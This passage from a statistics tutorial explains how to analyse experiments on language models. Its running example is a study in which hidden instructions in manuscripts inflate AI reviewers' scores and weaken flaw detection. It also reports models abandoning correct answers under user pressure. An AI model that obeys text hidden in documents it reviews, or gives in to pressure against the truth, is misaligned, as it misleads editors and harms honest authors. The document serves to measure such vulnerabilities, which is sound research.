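which is 2.12 for each manuscript. The test statistic is the square of the total excess divided by the total variance, or 6²/4.24 = 8.5, and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives *P* = .004. The pooled table has the same excess of 6 but a variance of 7.56, so the same calculation gives only 4.8 and *P* = .03.

Pooling can also bias the comparison when the numbers of runs are unequal. If most of the usable control runs come from the weak manuscript and most of the manipulated runs come from the strong one, the manipulated version will look better even if the manipulation has no effect.

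The separate tables can also belong to different providers. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is most useful when the effect has the same direction in every table, because opposite effects cancel. Fagerland and colleagues note that McNemar's test is a special case in which each table contains one pair of verdicts. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test still treats runs as the unit of analysis, so its conclusion applies only to the manuscripts tested.

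### Logistic regression and its failure at 0% and 100%

Logistic regression can handle all the factors of an experiment together. It models the logarithm of the odds of acceptance, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (manipulated) + *b*₂ × (strict prompt) + further terms.

The words in brackets stand for 1 if the condition applies and 0 otherwise. If a manipulation raises the acceptance rate from 6 of 30 to 24 of 30 under the neutral prompt, the odds rise from 1/4 to 4, so the odds ratio is 16 and *b*₁ is ln 16 = 2.77. The factors can also be numbers. The post on ICLR Blogposts about rigorous evaluations used logistic regression to show that two small models made more addition mistakes when the numbers had more digits and when the sum required more carrying.

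Logistic regression can't find best-fitting coefficients when the control and manipulated runs are completely separated, as hidden instructions tend to make them. Suppose that a model accepts none of 30 control runs and all 30 manipulated runs. The program looks for the coefficients that make these verdicts most probable. With *b*₀ = −5 and *b*₁ = 10, the probability of all 60 verdicts is 67%. With −10 and 20, it is 99.7%. Doubling both coefficients always raises the probability further, so no pair of values is best.

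Many programs stop partway through the fit and report a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. The test based on their ratio then gives a *P* value close to 1, so the clearest possible effect looks unsupported by the data. A single cell with a rate of 0% is enough to make the coefficient infinite, as with 0 of 30 against 5 of 30.

The usual remedy is a penalized regression that David Firth proposed in 1993. It adds a term to the log-likelihood that becomes very negative as the predicted rates approach 0% or 100%, which keeps the estimates finite. With only two versions to compare, this is the same as adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to each. The odds become 0.5/30.5 and 30.5/0.5, so the odds ratio is 61² = 3,721 and the coefficient is 8.2. For the *P* value, the analyst should compare the penalized likelihoods of the models with and without the effect, because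 dividing the coefficient by its standard error is still unreliable here.

An odds ratio of this kind depends more on the number of runs than on the model's behavior. With 100 runs per version and the same perfect separation, it would be 201² = 40,401. It is better to use the regression for the test and to report the counts and the difference in rates. If the experiment uses several manuscripts, the regression also needs a term for each one. A claim about manuscripts in general requires random effects that let both the acceptance rate and the effect of the manipulation vary between manuscripts.

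### Recomputing a published result

The letter by Choi and colleagues gives percentages for the detection of planted flaws but no counts. This is a reconstruction of the counts from the rounded percentages:

| Flaw and criterion | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, all flaws found | 152 of 270 = 56.3% | 69 of 270 = 25.6% |
| All three sections, all flaws found | 153 of 810 = 18.9% | 69 of 810 = 8.5% |
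| Results, at least one flaw found | 201 of 270 = 74.4% | 168 of 270 = 62.2% |

The first two rows are consistent with each other. For the results and discussion flaws, the overall counts leave one detection without the instruction and none with it. One detection in 270 is 0.4%, which agrees with the rates below 0.5% reported in the letter for these two flaws.

The denominator of 270 includes the third prompt, which the letter apparently left in its detection rates. The 88.9% detection rate that *Invisible Text Injection* gives for the results flaw with Google's model alone also supports this. It equals 80 of the 90 runs under three prompts, and no whole number out of the 60 runs under two prompts gives the same percentage.

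For the results flaw, the acceptance rate drops from 201 of 270 to 168 of 270, a difference of 12.2 percentage points with a Newcombe interval from 4.4 to 19.9. Fisher's test on these counts gives *P* = .003, which matches the published value. With 134 and 112 of 180, which give the same percentages, *P* would be about .02.

The reconstruction reproduces the published *P* value, but the test is a questionable choice. It treats the 270 reviews in each group as interchangeable, although they come from nine combinations of model and prompt. In the preprint's figures, Google's model appears to account for the whole drop. A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test stratified by the nine combinations would have suited the design better, but it requires the counts for each combination.

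## Comparing effects across providers and prompts

Suppose a hidden instruction significantly raises the scores that provider A's model gives, but has no significant effect on provider B's. It is tempting to conclude that A's model is more vulnerable, but this doesn't follow. In this invented example, each cell has 30 runs on one manuscript, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8:

| | Control | Manipulated | Effect | Standard error | *P* |
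|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | .02 |
| Provider B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | .15 |

The two effects differ by only 0.2 points, about the standard error of either one. The best-known name for this mistake comes from *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), but the mistake is still very common. In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) checked 200 articles whose titles claimed that something affects males and females differently. Only 48 (24%) supported the claim with a valid comparison. Another 111 tested each sex separately and compared whether each result was significant, and 18 ran the right test but reported that the difference was not significant.

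The mistake also occurs in research on language models. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticizes an earlier study for treating a factor as the explanation for a gap between two groups of languages if the gap was significant before adjusting for that factor but not after. Under that rule, a factor can count as the full explanation even if adjusting for it barely reduces the gap.

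### Testing a difference of differences

The right test is of the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects. If the effects come from separate runs, its standard error is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

In the example, the standard error of the difference is √(0.207² + 0.207²) = 0.29, so *t* is 0.2 / 0.29 = 0.68 and *P* is .49. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.8 points, so provider A's model could be much more vulnerable than provider B's or somewhat less vulnerable.

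Comparing only whether each effect is significant can also hide a real difference between them. If the effects were +0.35 and −0.35, neither would be significant (*P* = .10 for each), but the difference of 0.7 points would be (*P* = .02).

Acceptance rates work the same way. Suppose the manipulation raises provider A's acceptances from 3 to 12 of 30, and B's from 6 to 12 of 30. Fisher's test gives *P* = .015 for A and .16 for B. The effects are 30 and 20 percentage points, and the standard error of their difference is

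√[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 30] = 0.156.

The difference is therefore 10 points with a standard error of 15.6, which is no evidence that the providers differ.

Like the textbook interval for a single rate, this formula breaks down at 0% and 100%. A good substitute is to combine the Newcombe intervals of the two effects in the way that Newcombe combined two Wilson intervals. If A goes from 0 to 30 of 30 and B from 0 to 5 of 30, the effects are 100 points (interval 84 to 100) and 16.7 points (2.0 to 33.6). The difference is 83 points, with limits of

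83.3 − √(16.0² + 16.9²) = 60 and 83.3 + √(0² + 14.7²) = 98.

With several manuscripts, the experimenter can calculate the difference of differences for each one and analyze those numbers like any other paired differences. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of how often small models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They moved a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question and drew 20 answers per question in each version. On 36 shared questions, the move made Qwen2.5-3B abandon correct answers 19.0 percentage points more often (*P* = .046) and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The 26.8-point difference between the two models' effects was significant (*P* = .0059).

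Their paper reports two *P* values for Qwen3-4B's 7.8 points, .10 in one table and .017 in another. A reader who compared verdicts would get a different answer from each table, but the direct test of the difference doesn't depend on either. (The two instructions also differed slightly in wording. When Gupta and colleagues moved an identical sentence in a second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the models differed by 6.1 points and *P* was only just below .05.)

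### Percentages and odds can disagree

These four invented models show how an interaction can exist in percentage points but not in odds, or the reverse:

| | Control | Manipulated | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 90% | +40 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 98.8% | +9 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 10% | 30% | +20 | 3.9 |
| Model 4 | 40% | 60% | +20 | 2.25 |

Models 1 and 2 show a large interaction when the manipulation's effect is measured in percentage points, but none when it is measured in odds. For models 3 and 4, the manipulation has the same effect in percentage points but a larger effect on model 3's odds. Logistic regression tests for an interaction in odds, so its result can contradict that of a test on the percentages from the same runs.

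Percentage points are the better scale for an editor who wants to know how many more papers would get a favourable review. Odds make more sense if the manipulation shifts every model by the same amount on some underlying scale of opinion, because the same shift changes a rate less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The choice matters less if the manipulation raises one model's rate and lowers another's, because the effects then have opposite signs on both scales. The report should include the rate in every cell so that readers can calculate the effects on either scale.

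### The strict prompt and the top of the scale

Choi and colleagues write that strict prompting "worsened" the inflation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores. The scores rose by 2.50 points under the neutral prompt and 2.98 under the strict one. The interaction of 0.48 points is statistically significant for these four texts, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the runs were independent.

The manipulated papers already had the maximum score of 5.00 under the neutral prompt, so the strict prompt could not raise their scores. The gap must therefore have widened to 2.98 points entirely because the average control score fell, from 2.50 under the neutral prompt to 2.02 or lower under the strict one. For example, 120 fives with the instruction, and 117 twos and three threes without it, would reproduce both the published gap and its interval of 2.95 to 3.00.

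The strict prompt lowered the scores of papers without the hidden instruction and had no visible effect on the scores of papers with it. The gap between them therefore widened, which hurts an honest author who competes with a cheat. But the wider gap isn't evidence that the strict prompt made the model more likely to follow the hidden text, which is how many readers would understand "worsened".

One way to allow for a ceiling is to divide each rise by the room available. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, call a measure of this kind the fraction of headroom:

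(score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline).

They used this measure to compare models on English and Spanish tasks of unequal difficulty. If the control score is the baseline, Gemini's rise is 100% of the headroom under both prompts, and the interaction disappears. The measure also reverses the order of the other two models under the neutral prompt, with Claude 3 Haiku gaining 99% of the headroom and GPT-4o mini 92%. A figure of 100% doesn't show how far the scores would have risen on a longer scale.

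A better remedy is to add an outcome that can still vary between conditions. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for 100 pieces of software, using four prompts and ten model configurations. The usual measure, the share of code lines that the tests run, had a median of 100% in all 40 combinations, so it could hardly distinguish them. They therefore also planted small faults in the code and counted how many the tests caught, and this number did vary between combinations.

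### One provider behind a pooled result

Averaging over providers can hide an interaction completely. In the medical experiment, the preprint gives separate detection rates for the results flaw with Google's model. Subtracting its counts from the reconstructed totals gives the figures for the other two models:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 80 of 90 (88.9%) | 43 of 90 (47.8%) | −37 |
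| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 121 of 180 (67.2%) | 125 of 180 (69.4%) | +4 |
| All three | 201 of 270 (74.4%) | 168 of 270 (62.2%) | −33 |

The pooled rate fell by 12.2 points, and Google's model accounts for more than the whole decrease. Its rate fell by 41.1 points while the combined rate of the other two models rose by 2.2, a difference of 43.3 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 59, counting runs as independent). The pooled figure therefore greatly understates the fall for Google's model and has the wrong sign for the other two combined. Those two models' rise of 4 detections is also a combined figure, so one may have got worse and the other better.

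Pooling can also hide real effects when they cancel out. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), models judged moral dilemmas with the story in English or Chinese. The pooled effect of the story's language was close to zero because Chinese stories made some models more lenient and others harsher.

A simple check is to repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of how well models understand implied meaning, found that the effect of the test language depended on the models' origin. The estimate of this interaction ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 and stayed significant whichever of the eight models was left out. The pooled result on flaw detection would fail this check, because it changes from −12.2 to +2.2 points when Google's model is left out.

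### Analysis of variance for the whole table

Testing pairs of cells one by one becomes unwieldy in a large design. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) covers all the cells at once by splitting the variation in the outcome into a share for each factor and interaction, usually written η², and a remainder. To test a factor, the analyst divides its share and the remainder by their respective degrees of freedom, then takes the ratio of the first result to the second, called *F*. A factor with ten levels has nine degrees of freedom, and an interaction has the product of its factors' degrees of freedom.

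Al-Ahmad and colleagues analyzed the share of planted faults caught in this way. The fourth column, which is not in their paper, gives the share that noise alone would produce on average:

| | Degrees of freedom | Share of variance (η²) | Share expected from noise | *F* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 5.21 | < .001 |
| Prompt | 3 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.03 | .007 |
| Model × prompt | 27 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.91 | .003 |

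They conclude that the choice of model matters 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, and advise people to choose the model first. That ratio uses only the main effects. After noise is subtracted, the model accounts for about 1.7% of the variance, the prompt for 0.4% and the interaction for 1.1%. For someone who has already chosen a model, the choice of prompt involves both the prompt's main effect and the interaction, which together are nearly as large as the model's main effect. The interaction was concentrated in a few configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking varied by 10 points across prompts, while no model from another company varied by more than 4.

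This ANOVA has no term for the piece of software, although every cell used the same 100 pieces. It therefore counts differences in their difficulty as residual error. Those differences may also distort the comparison of models, because only 2,099 of the 4,000 sets of tests ran properly. DeepSeek's results are based on 7 to 25 pieces per cell, and those may have been the easy ones. With a term for each piece, the analysis would compare models on the same software.

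Leaving out interactions causes a similar problem. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fitted a statistical model with main effects only, and warns that the unexplained variation includes interactions as well as run-to-run noise. Treating all of that variation as noise overestimates the language model's randomness.

### Regression with interaction terms

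A regression can express the same analysis. For the two-prompt experiment invented at the start, with acceptance rates of 20%, 80%, 10% and 30%, it is

rate = 20 + 60 × (manipulated) − 10 × (strict) − 40 × (manipulated and strict),

where each bracket is 1 or 0 as before. The coefficient of 60 is the manipulation's effect under the neutral prompt, and the main effect is 40. Analysts often confuse the two, because software labels the coefficient simply "manipulated". Coding the levels as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 makes the coefficients equal to the main effects and leaves the interaction at −40.

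Benito-Santos and colleagues found that multilingual models had an average disadvantage of only 0.03 in Spanish compared with English across all tasks and scoring methods, although the regression coefficient for Spanish was −0.16, which suggests a much larger disadvantage. For models trained on a single language, the average difference was practically zero (*P* = .85), although the coefficient was −0.08.

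Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, provide a clear example of how to report interactions. They tested systems that look up legal passages before answering, crossing three search models with two language models on 100 questions. The regression had a term for each question and clustered standard errors. For whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.2 had these effects:

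| Search model | Effect of the switch (standard error) | Difference from the Kanon 2 effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding 3 Large | −9.0 points (4.2) | −11.0 points (5.2) |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | −10.0 points (4.8) | −12.0 points (5.0) |
| Kanon 2 | +2.0 points (2.7) | |

The third column gives direct tests of the differences between effects, and both differences are significant (*P* = .03 and .02). The second column shows two significant effects and one non-significant effect, which alone would not establish that the effects differ. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon 2, so an independent repeat would be useful.

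They interpret the results for correct answers less carefully. The interaction was not significant (*P* = .96), and they conclude that the gains from the two components are additive. The test doesn't establish this, because with 100 questions it could probably miss an interaction of several points. To claim that effects are equal, researchers need an interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues took this approach to support their claim that moving the instruction had no effect on Qwen3-4B. The estimated effect was 0.7 points, and they ruled out effects larger than 4.5 points in either direction, a limit they had set beforehand.

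### Random effects for inputs

For a conclusion about inputs in general, the regression needs random effects for the tested inputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes them for both test items and prompt wordings, and treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose those deliberately. For an experiment on hidden instructions, such a model could be

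score = fixed effects and interactions + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ × (manipulated) + random error.

Here *u*ᵢ is how far manuscript *i* scores above or below average, and *v*ᵢ is how far the manipulation's effect on that manuscript differs from the average effect. The standard deviation of *v*ᵢ is the τ in the formula for the variance of an average effect.

Many published analyses include only *u*ᵢ. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how models that handle images give in to pressure from users, fitted a logistic regression of this kind. Differences between items made up about 45% of the variance on the regression's underlying scale, so a term for items was necessary. The interaction between the type of pressure and the conversational setting was highly significant (*P* < 10⁻¹⁰). But the regression lets items differ only in their general level and assumes that pressure affects them all equally.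 If the effect of pressure varies between items, that *P* value is too small for conclusions about new items. If the interaction between provider and manipulation is the main question, the regression also needs a random term that lets this interaction vary between manuscripts.

For ordinal scores, ordered regression can include the same terms. A tutorial from tidyverse, a family of packages for the statistics program R, compares three language models on 25 questions, with three runs each, and grades answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Its regression includes a random term for each question.

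### How many tests a design invites

A full ANOVA of the 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 design in Choi and colleagues' letter tests four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. That makes 15 tests. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) give the same figure in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*. They point out that most researchers don't notice the problem because the software prints all the tests at once. Of the 819 articles they checked from six psychology journals, nearly half used an ANOVA with several factors, and only about 1% of those made any correction.

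Comparing cells directly is worse because it takes more tests. The letter's design has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 pairs of cells that differ only in the instruction. Testing each pair on two outcomes takes 48 tests, which at the 5% level would produce 2.4 false positives on average if the instruction had no effect. Comparing every cell with every other would take 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 tests per outcome.

### Holm's and Benjamini–Hochberg's corrections

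The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and detects more real effects. The analyst sorts the *P* values from smallest to largest and compares the first with .05/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests, the second with .05/(*k* − 1), and so on. When a *P* value exceeds its limit, the analyst treats that result and all later ones as non-significant. The probability of one or more false alarms in the whole set is then at most 5%.

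The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a weaker aim. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. The analyst compares the *P* value of rank *i* with .05 × *i*/*k*, finds the highest rank that passes, and declares that result and all those above it in the list significant. For five invented *P* values:

| Rank | *P* | Holm's limit | Significant by Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant by Benjamini–Hochberg |
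|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .004 | .0100 | Yes | .01 | Yes |
| 2 | .012 | .0125 | Yes | .02 | Yes |
| 3 | .032 | .0167 | No | .03 | Yes |
| 4 | .036 | .0250 | No | .04 | Yes |
| 5 | .300 | .0500 | No | .05 | No |

Only the first result would be significant under Bonferroni's limit of .01. The third is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit but still counts as significant because the fourth is below its limit. In a starker example from Cramer and colleagues, *P* values of .0195, .0288 and .0329 are all significant without correction and under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none is significant under Holm.

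Holm's method suits a small set of claims when each must be reliable on its own, while Benjamini–Hochberg is better for searching through many possibilities, such as 50 prompts, if the experimenter will retest the significant results. New runs are easy to collect with language models, so there is seldom a good reason to skip the retest.

Al-Ahmad and colleagues tested 703 pairs of cells. If no cells differed, about 35 pairs would still appear significant without correction. After Holm's correction, 81 pairs were significant, so most of these differences are probably real. In the medical experiment, the *P* value of .003 for the results flaw would also remain significant after Holm's correction for the eight detection rates that the team compared. However, no correction for multiple tests would have shown that the effect came from one provider.

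### Naming a few comparisons in advance

A correction for multiple tests depends on which tests are included, and researchers can disagree about that. Gupta and colleagues applied Holm's method to their difference between models (*P* = .0059) using three sets of tests. The difference was significant among the six primary tests, where the limit was .0167, but not among the 13 tests of that experiment (limit .0042) or all 41 tests in the paper (limit .0021). They prefer the set of six, arguing that replications and control checks shouldn't count against the main claims. This argument is reasonable, but it is much more convincing if researchers publish the list of primary tests before the first run.

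Naming comparisons in advance also preserves the ability to detect real effects. Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a single test at the 5% level. If that test is one of 24 and the analyst uses the Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to 39%. Cramer and colleagues note that a single hypothesis stated beforehand needs no correction.

For the medical experiment, the team could have named six comparisons. Three would measure the instruction's effect on each provider's scores under the neutral prompt, averaged over the four versions, and three would measure how that effect changed under the strict prompt. Holm's limits for six tests start at .0083. The team could still have reported everything else as exploratory.

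It also helps to state the smallest interaction that would matter. Under the analysis plan of a Danish diabetes trial, *Quality of life, patient satisfaction, and cardiovascular outcomes*, an interaction counts only if it passes the Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold and is large enough to matter to patients. For review scores, the researchers might set the minimum at half a point. Gemini's interaction of 0.48 would then have been slightly too small, even without the finding that it came entirely from the honest papers.

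## Deciding how many runs and how many inputs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if the true effect has a particular size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size. The size they plan for should be the smallest effect worth detecting. An editor who would ban AI reviews over a ten-point rise in acceptances, but would ignore a two-point rise, needs an experiment that can detect ten points. Published effects are a poor guide to this size, because significant results are more likely to be published and tend to overestimate the true effect.

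### Two worked cases

Suppose the runs are independent, each of two groups has *n* runs, and single scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference is then σ√(2/*n*), and a difference is significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For that point to reach the significance limit, the true effect δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

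*n* = 2σ² × (2.8/δ)².

For a difference of half a point and a standard deviation of 1, this is 62.7 runs per group. The *t*-test needs slightly more, about 64, because it estimates the standard deviation. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point takes four times as many runs.

For acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the usual normal formula is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

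To detect a difference between rates of 20% and 40%, the normal-approximation formula gives (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.04, or about 82 runs per group. Fisher's test is stricter and requires about 91. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 199 runs per group, even by the normal approximation.

With 30 runs per group, Fisher's test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 20% and 40%. The test is more sensitive if the control rate is zero, as in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. Six acceptances in 30 manipulated runs are then enough for significance, and a model with a true acceptance rate of 25% produces at least six about 80% of the time.

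### Why interactions need more runs

In a 2 × 2 design with *N* runs in total, a main effect compares the mean of one half of the runs with the mean of the other, so its variance is 4σ²/*N*. The interaction adds two cell means and subtracts the other two, with *N*/4 runs in each cell. Each cell mean has a variance of 4σ²/*N*, so the interaction has a variance of 16σ²/*N* and a standard error twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore requires four times as many runs, and detecting an interaction half as large requires sixteen times as many. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a main effect of half a point requires 128 runs, an interaction of half a point requires 512, and an interaction of a quarter of a point requires 2,048.

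The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized the factor of sixteen in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), and explained it further in a 2023 post with the same title. The example in the first post is a study with 80% power for a main effect and an interaction half as large. The true interaction is 2.8/4 = 0.7 standard errors, so the power to detect it is about 11%. Any estimate that reaches significance is at least 1.96/0.7 = 2.8 times the true size.

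A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* has the same ratios. Interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations need 664, 2,656 and 10,624 participants. (These totals are nearly twice what the formula above gives, so the table must use different assumptions.)

Whether an interaction is likely to be small depends on its shape, which *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* makes the basis of its sample-size advice. Suppose a manipulation adds half a point under the neutral prompt. An experiment with that prompt alone needs 64 runs in each of two cells. To show that a strict prompt changes the effect, the experimenter needs:

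| Effect under the strict prompt | Interaction | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 (reversed) | −1.00 | 32 | 128 |
| 0 (eliminated) | −0.50 | 128 | 512 |
| +0.15 (reduced by 70%) | −0.35 | 261 | 1,044 |
| +0.25 (halved) | −0.25 | 512 | 2,048 |

The blog Data Colada makes the same point about psychology experiments. If a two-cell study has 100 participants, a 2 × 2 follow-up needs 800 to show with equal power that a second factor reduces the effect by 70%. A strict prompt could plausibly protect a model only partly, and few published experiments have enough runs to detect this.

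### Dividing a budget between inputs and runs

The figures so far apply to the tested inputs only. For a claim about manuscripts in general, the variance of the average effect is τ²/*m* + 2σ²/(*mr*), where *m* is the number of base inputs and *r* the number of runs per version. Suppose that the budget is 240 calls, the true effect varies between manuscripts with a standard deviation τ of 0.6 points, and single runs vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.5:

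| Inputs | Runs per version | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0.31 | ±0.98 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.18 | ±0.41 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.11 | ±0.23 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.08 | ±0.17 |

Every row has 120 runs of each version, so run-to-run noise adds the same amount to the variance in each row, and only the uncertainty from the choice of manuscripts changes. The margin shrinks even faster than the standard error because a *t* interval based on four values has a much larger multiplier than one based on more values.

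If inputs cost nothing, one run per version is therefore the most precise choice. But somebody has to find each manuscript, remove identifying details and prepare its versions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs when inputs have a price. Adapted to two versions of each input, their formula is

*r* = (σ/τ) × √(cost of an input / cost of a call).

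If preparing a manuscript costs as much as 25 calls, the best number is 0.5/0.6 × 5, or about four runs per version.

Extra runs have diminishing returns. In an example by Miller, answers are right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of a model's average score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

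Zhou and colleagues found much smaller gains from repeated runs in practice. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same pass-or-fail result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little noise to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than about 23%. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably have been more useful at a higher one.

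These gains apply to single scores. When an experimenter compares two versions of the same manuscript, differences in difficulty between manuscripts cancel out. Run-to-run noise then makes up a larger share of the variance, so two or three runs per version are often worthwhile.

Adding inputs doesn't reduce uncertainty that comes from other sources, such as the choice of prompt or scaffold. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) studied rankings of models that use scaffolds to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and some models did better with one than with another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, an experimenter who tests 500 manuscripts with one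 strict prompt learns little about other strict prompts.

### Varying the prompt instead of repeating it

One remedy is to use many wordings without adding model calls. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, did this for benchmarks by randomly choosing the task description, example answers, format and option labels for each question. If all questions share a setting that happens to suit the model, many scores rise together. Choosing settings separately makes these effects mostly cancel out. On the HellaSwag benchmark, the average correlation between questions fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

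Bringing the standard deviation of the average score down to two percentage points took about 3 runs of the benchmark instead of 6.5. Part of this reduction came from varying several features of the prompt at once, whereas the 6.5 runs varied only one. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many rewordings an evaluation needs.

In an experiment on hidden instructions, each manuscript can have its own wording of the neutral prompt and of the strict prompt. The control and manipulated versions of a manuscript must use the same wordings, or differences in wording will add noise to the comparison.

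### How repetition affects rankings

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompts. Of the 12 resulting single-run rankings, ten ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. They report that adding a second run removed about 83% of these reversals, although the standard error fell by only 5% between one run and three.

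This probably overstates the value of a second run. The reference ranking includes the runs being judged, so two runs already make up two thirds of its data. Eight models also form 28 pairs, and one near-tie among them is enough to count a ranking as unstable.

With more inputs, the main conclusions can be stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used an AI judge to compare models' answers with a baseline's on roughly 500 to 805 prompts, and repeated the comparison ten times. Individual verdicts changed, but no model's overall win or loss against the baseline did. However, two closely matched models swapped places in four of the ten repeats.

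A ranking that stays the same across repeated runs may still change with new inputs. When Zhou and colleagues accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable. For prompt rankings, *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top prompt frequently changed between evaluation conditions, especially on small budgets. It recommends choosing the prompt with the best lower confidence limit instead of the best average.

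### When many runs on few inputs are right

A claim about one document requires runs on that document only. For example, a journal that wants to know whether a particular submission can sway its reviewing software doesn't need to test other manuscripts.

Rare behaviour also takes many runs to detect. If a model follows a hidden instruction in 1% of runs on some manuscript, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 runs is only 26%, because 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. For a 95% chance, the experimenter needs 299 runs. If the behaviour never occurs in *n* runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 runs. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs across manuscripts in general, it is still better to spread the runs over many manuscripts.

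A third reason is to study the variation itself. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) ran each of 41 data science questions 100 times. On some of the harder ones, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded and failed about equally often. A hundred runs measure such a success rate to within about ten percentage points, whereas three runs can easily all agree by chance.

### Run counts in published experiments

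Two more experiments show how widely the numbers vary. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) used three runs for each scenario, model and condition. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models keep playing an assigned character, used 25 conversations per cell.

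| Experiment | Inputs | Runs per input and condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 4 versions of one paper | 30 | Probably 2,160 |
| Tomazini and colleagues | 180 manuscripts | 1 | 2,160 |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 scenarios | 3 | 216 |
| Leins and colleagues | 1 scenario, 2 strengths of character | 25 | 1,200 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 problems | 5 | 15,840 |

Lee and colleagues ran each cell three times, which is too few for Fisher's test to find a significant difference within one scenario. They pooled the scenarios and used McNemar's test for paired outcomes, Fisher's test for comparisons between models, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired continuous measures. Their 36 pairs per model came from 12 scenarios with three runs each. Averaging the three runs first would have avoided pseudoreplication, which is treating repeated runs of the same scenario as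 independent. A sign-flip test on the 12 scenarios can still give a *P* value as low as 2/2¹² ≈ .0005. In a follow-up with five runs per model, they reported the counts without formal tests.

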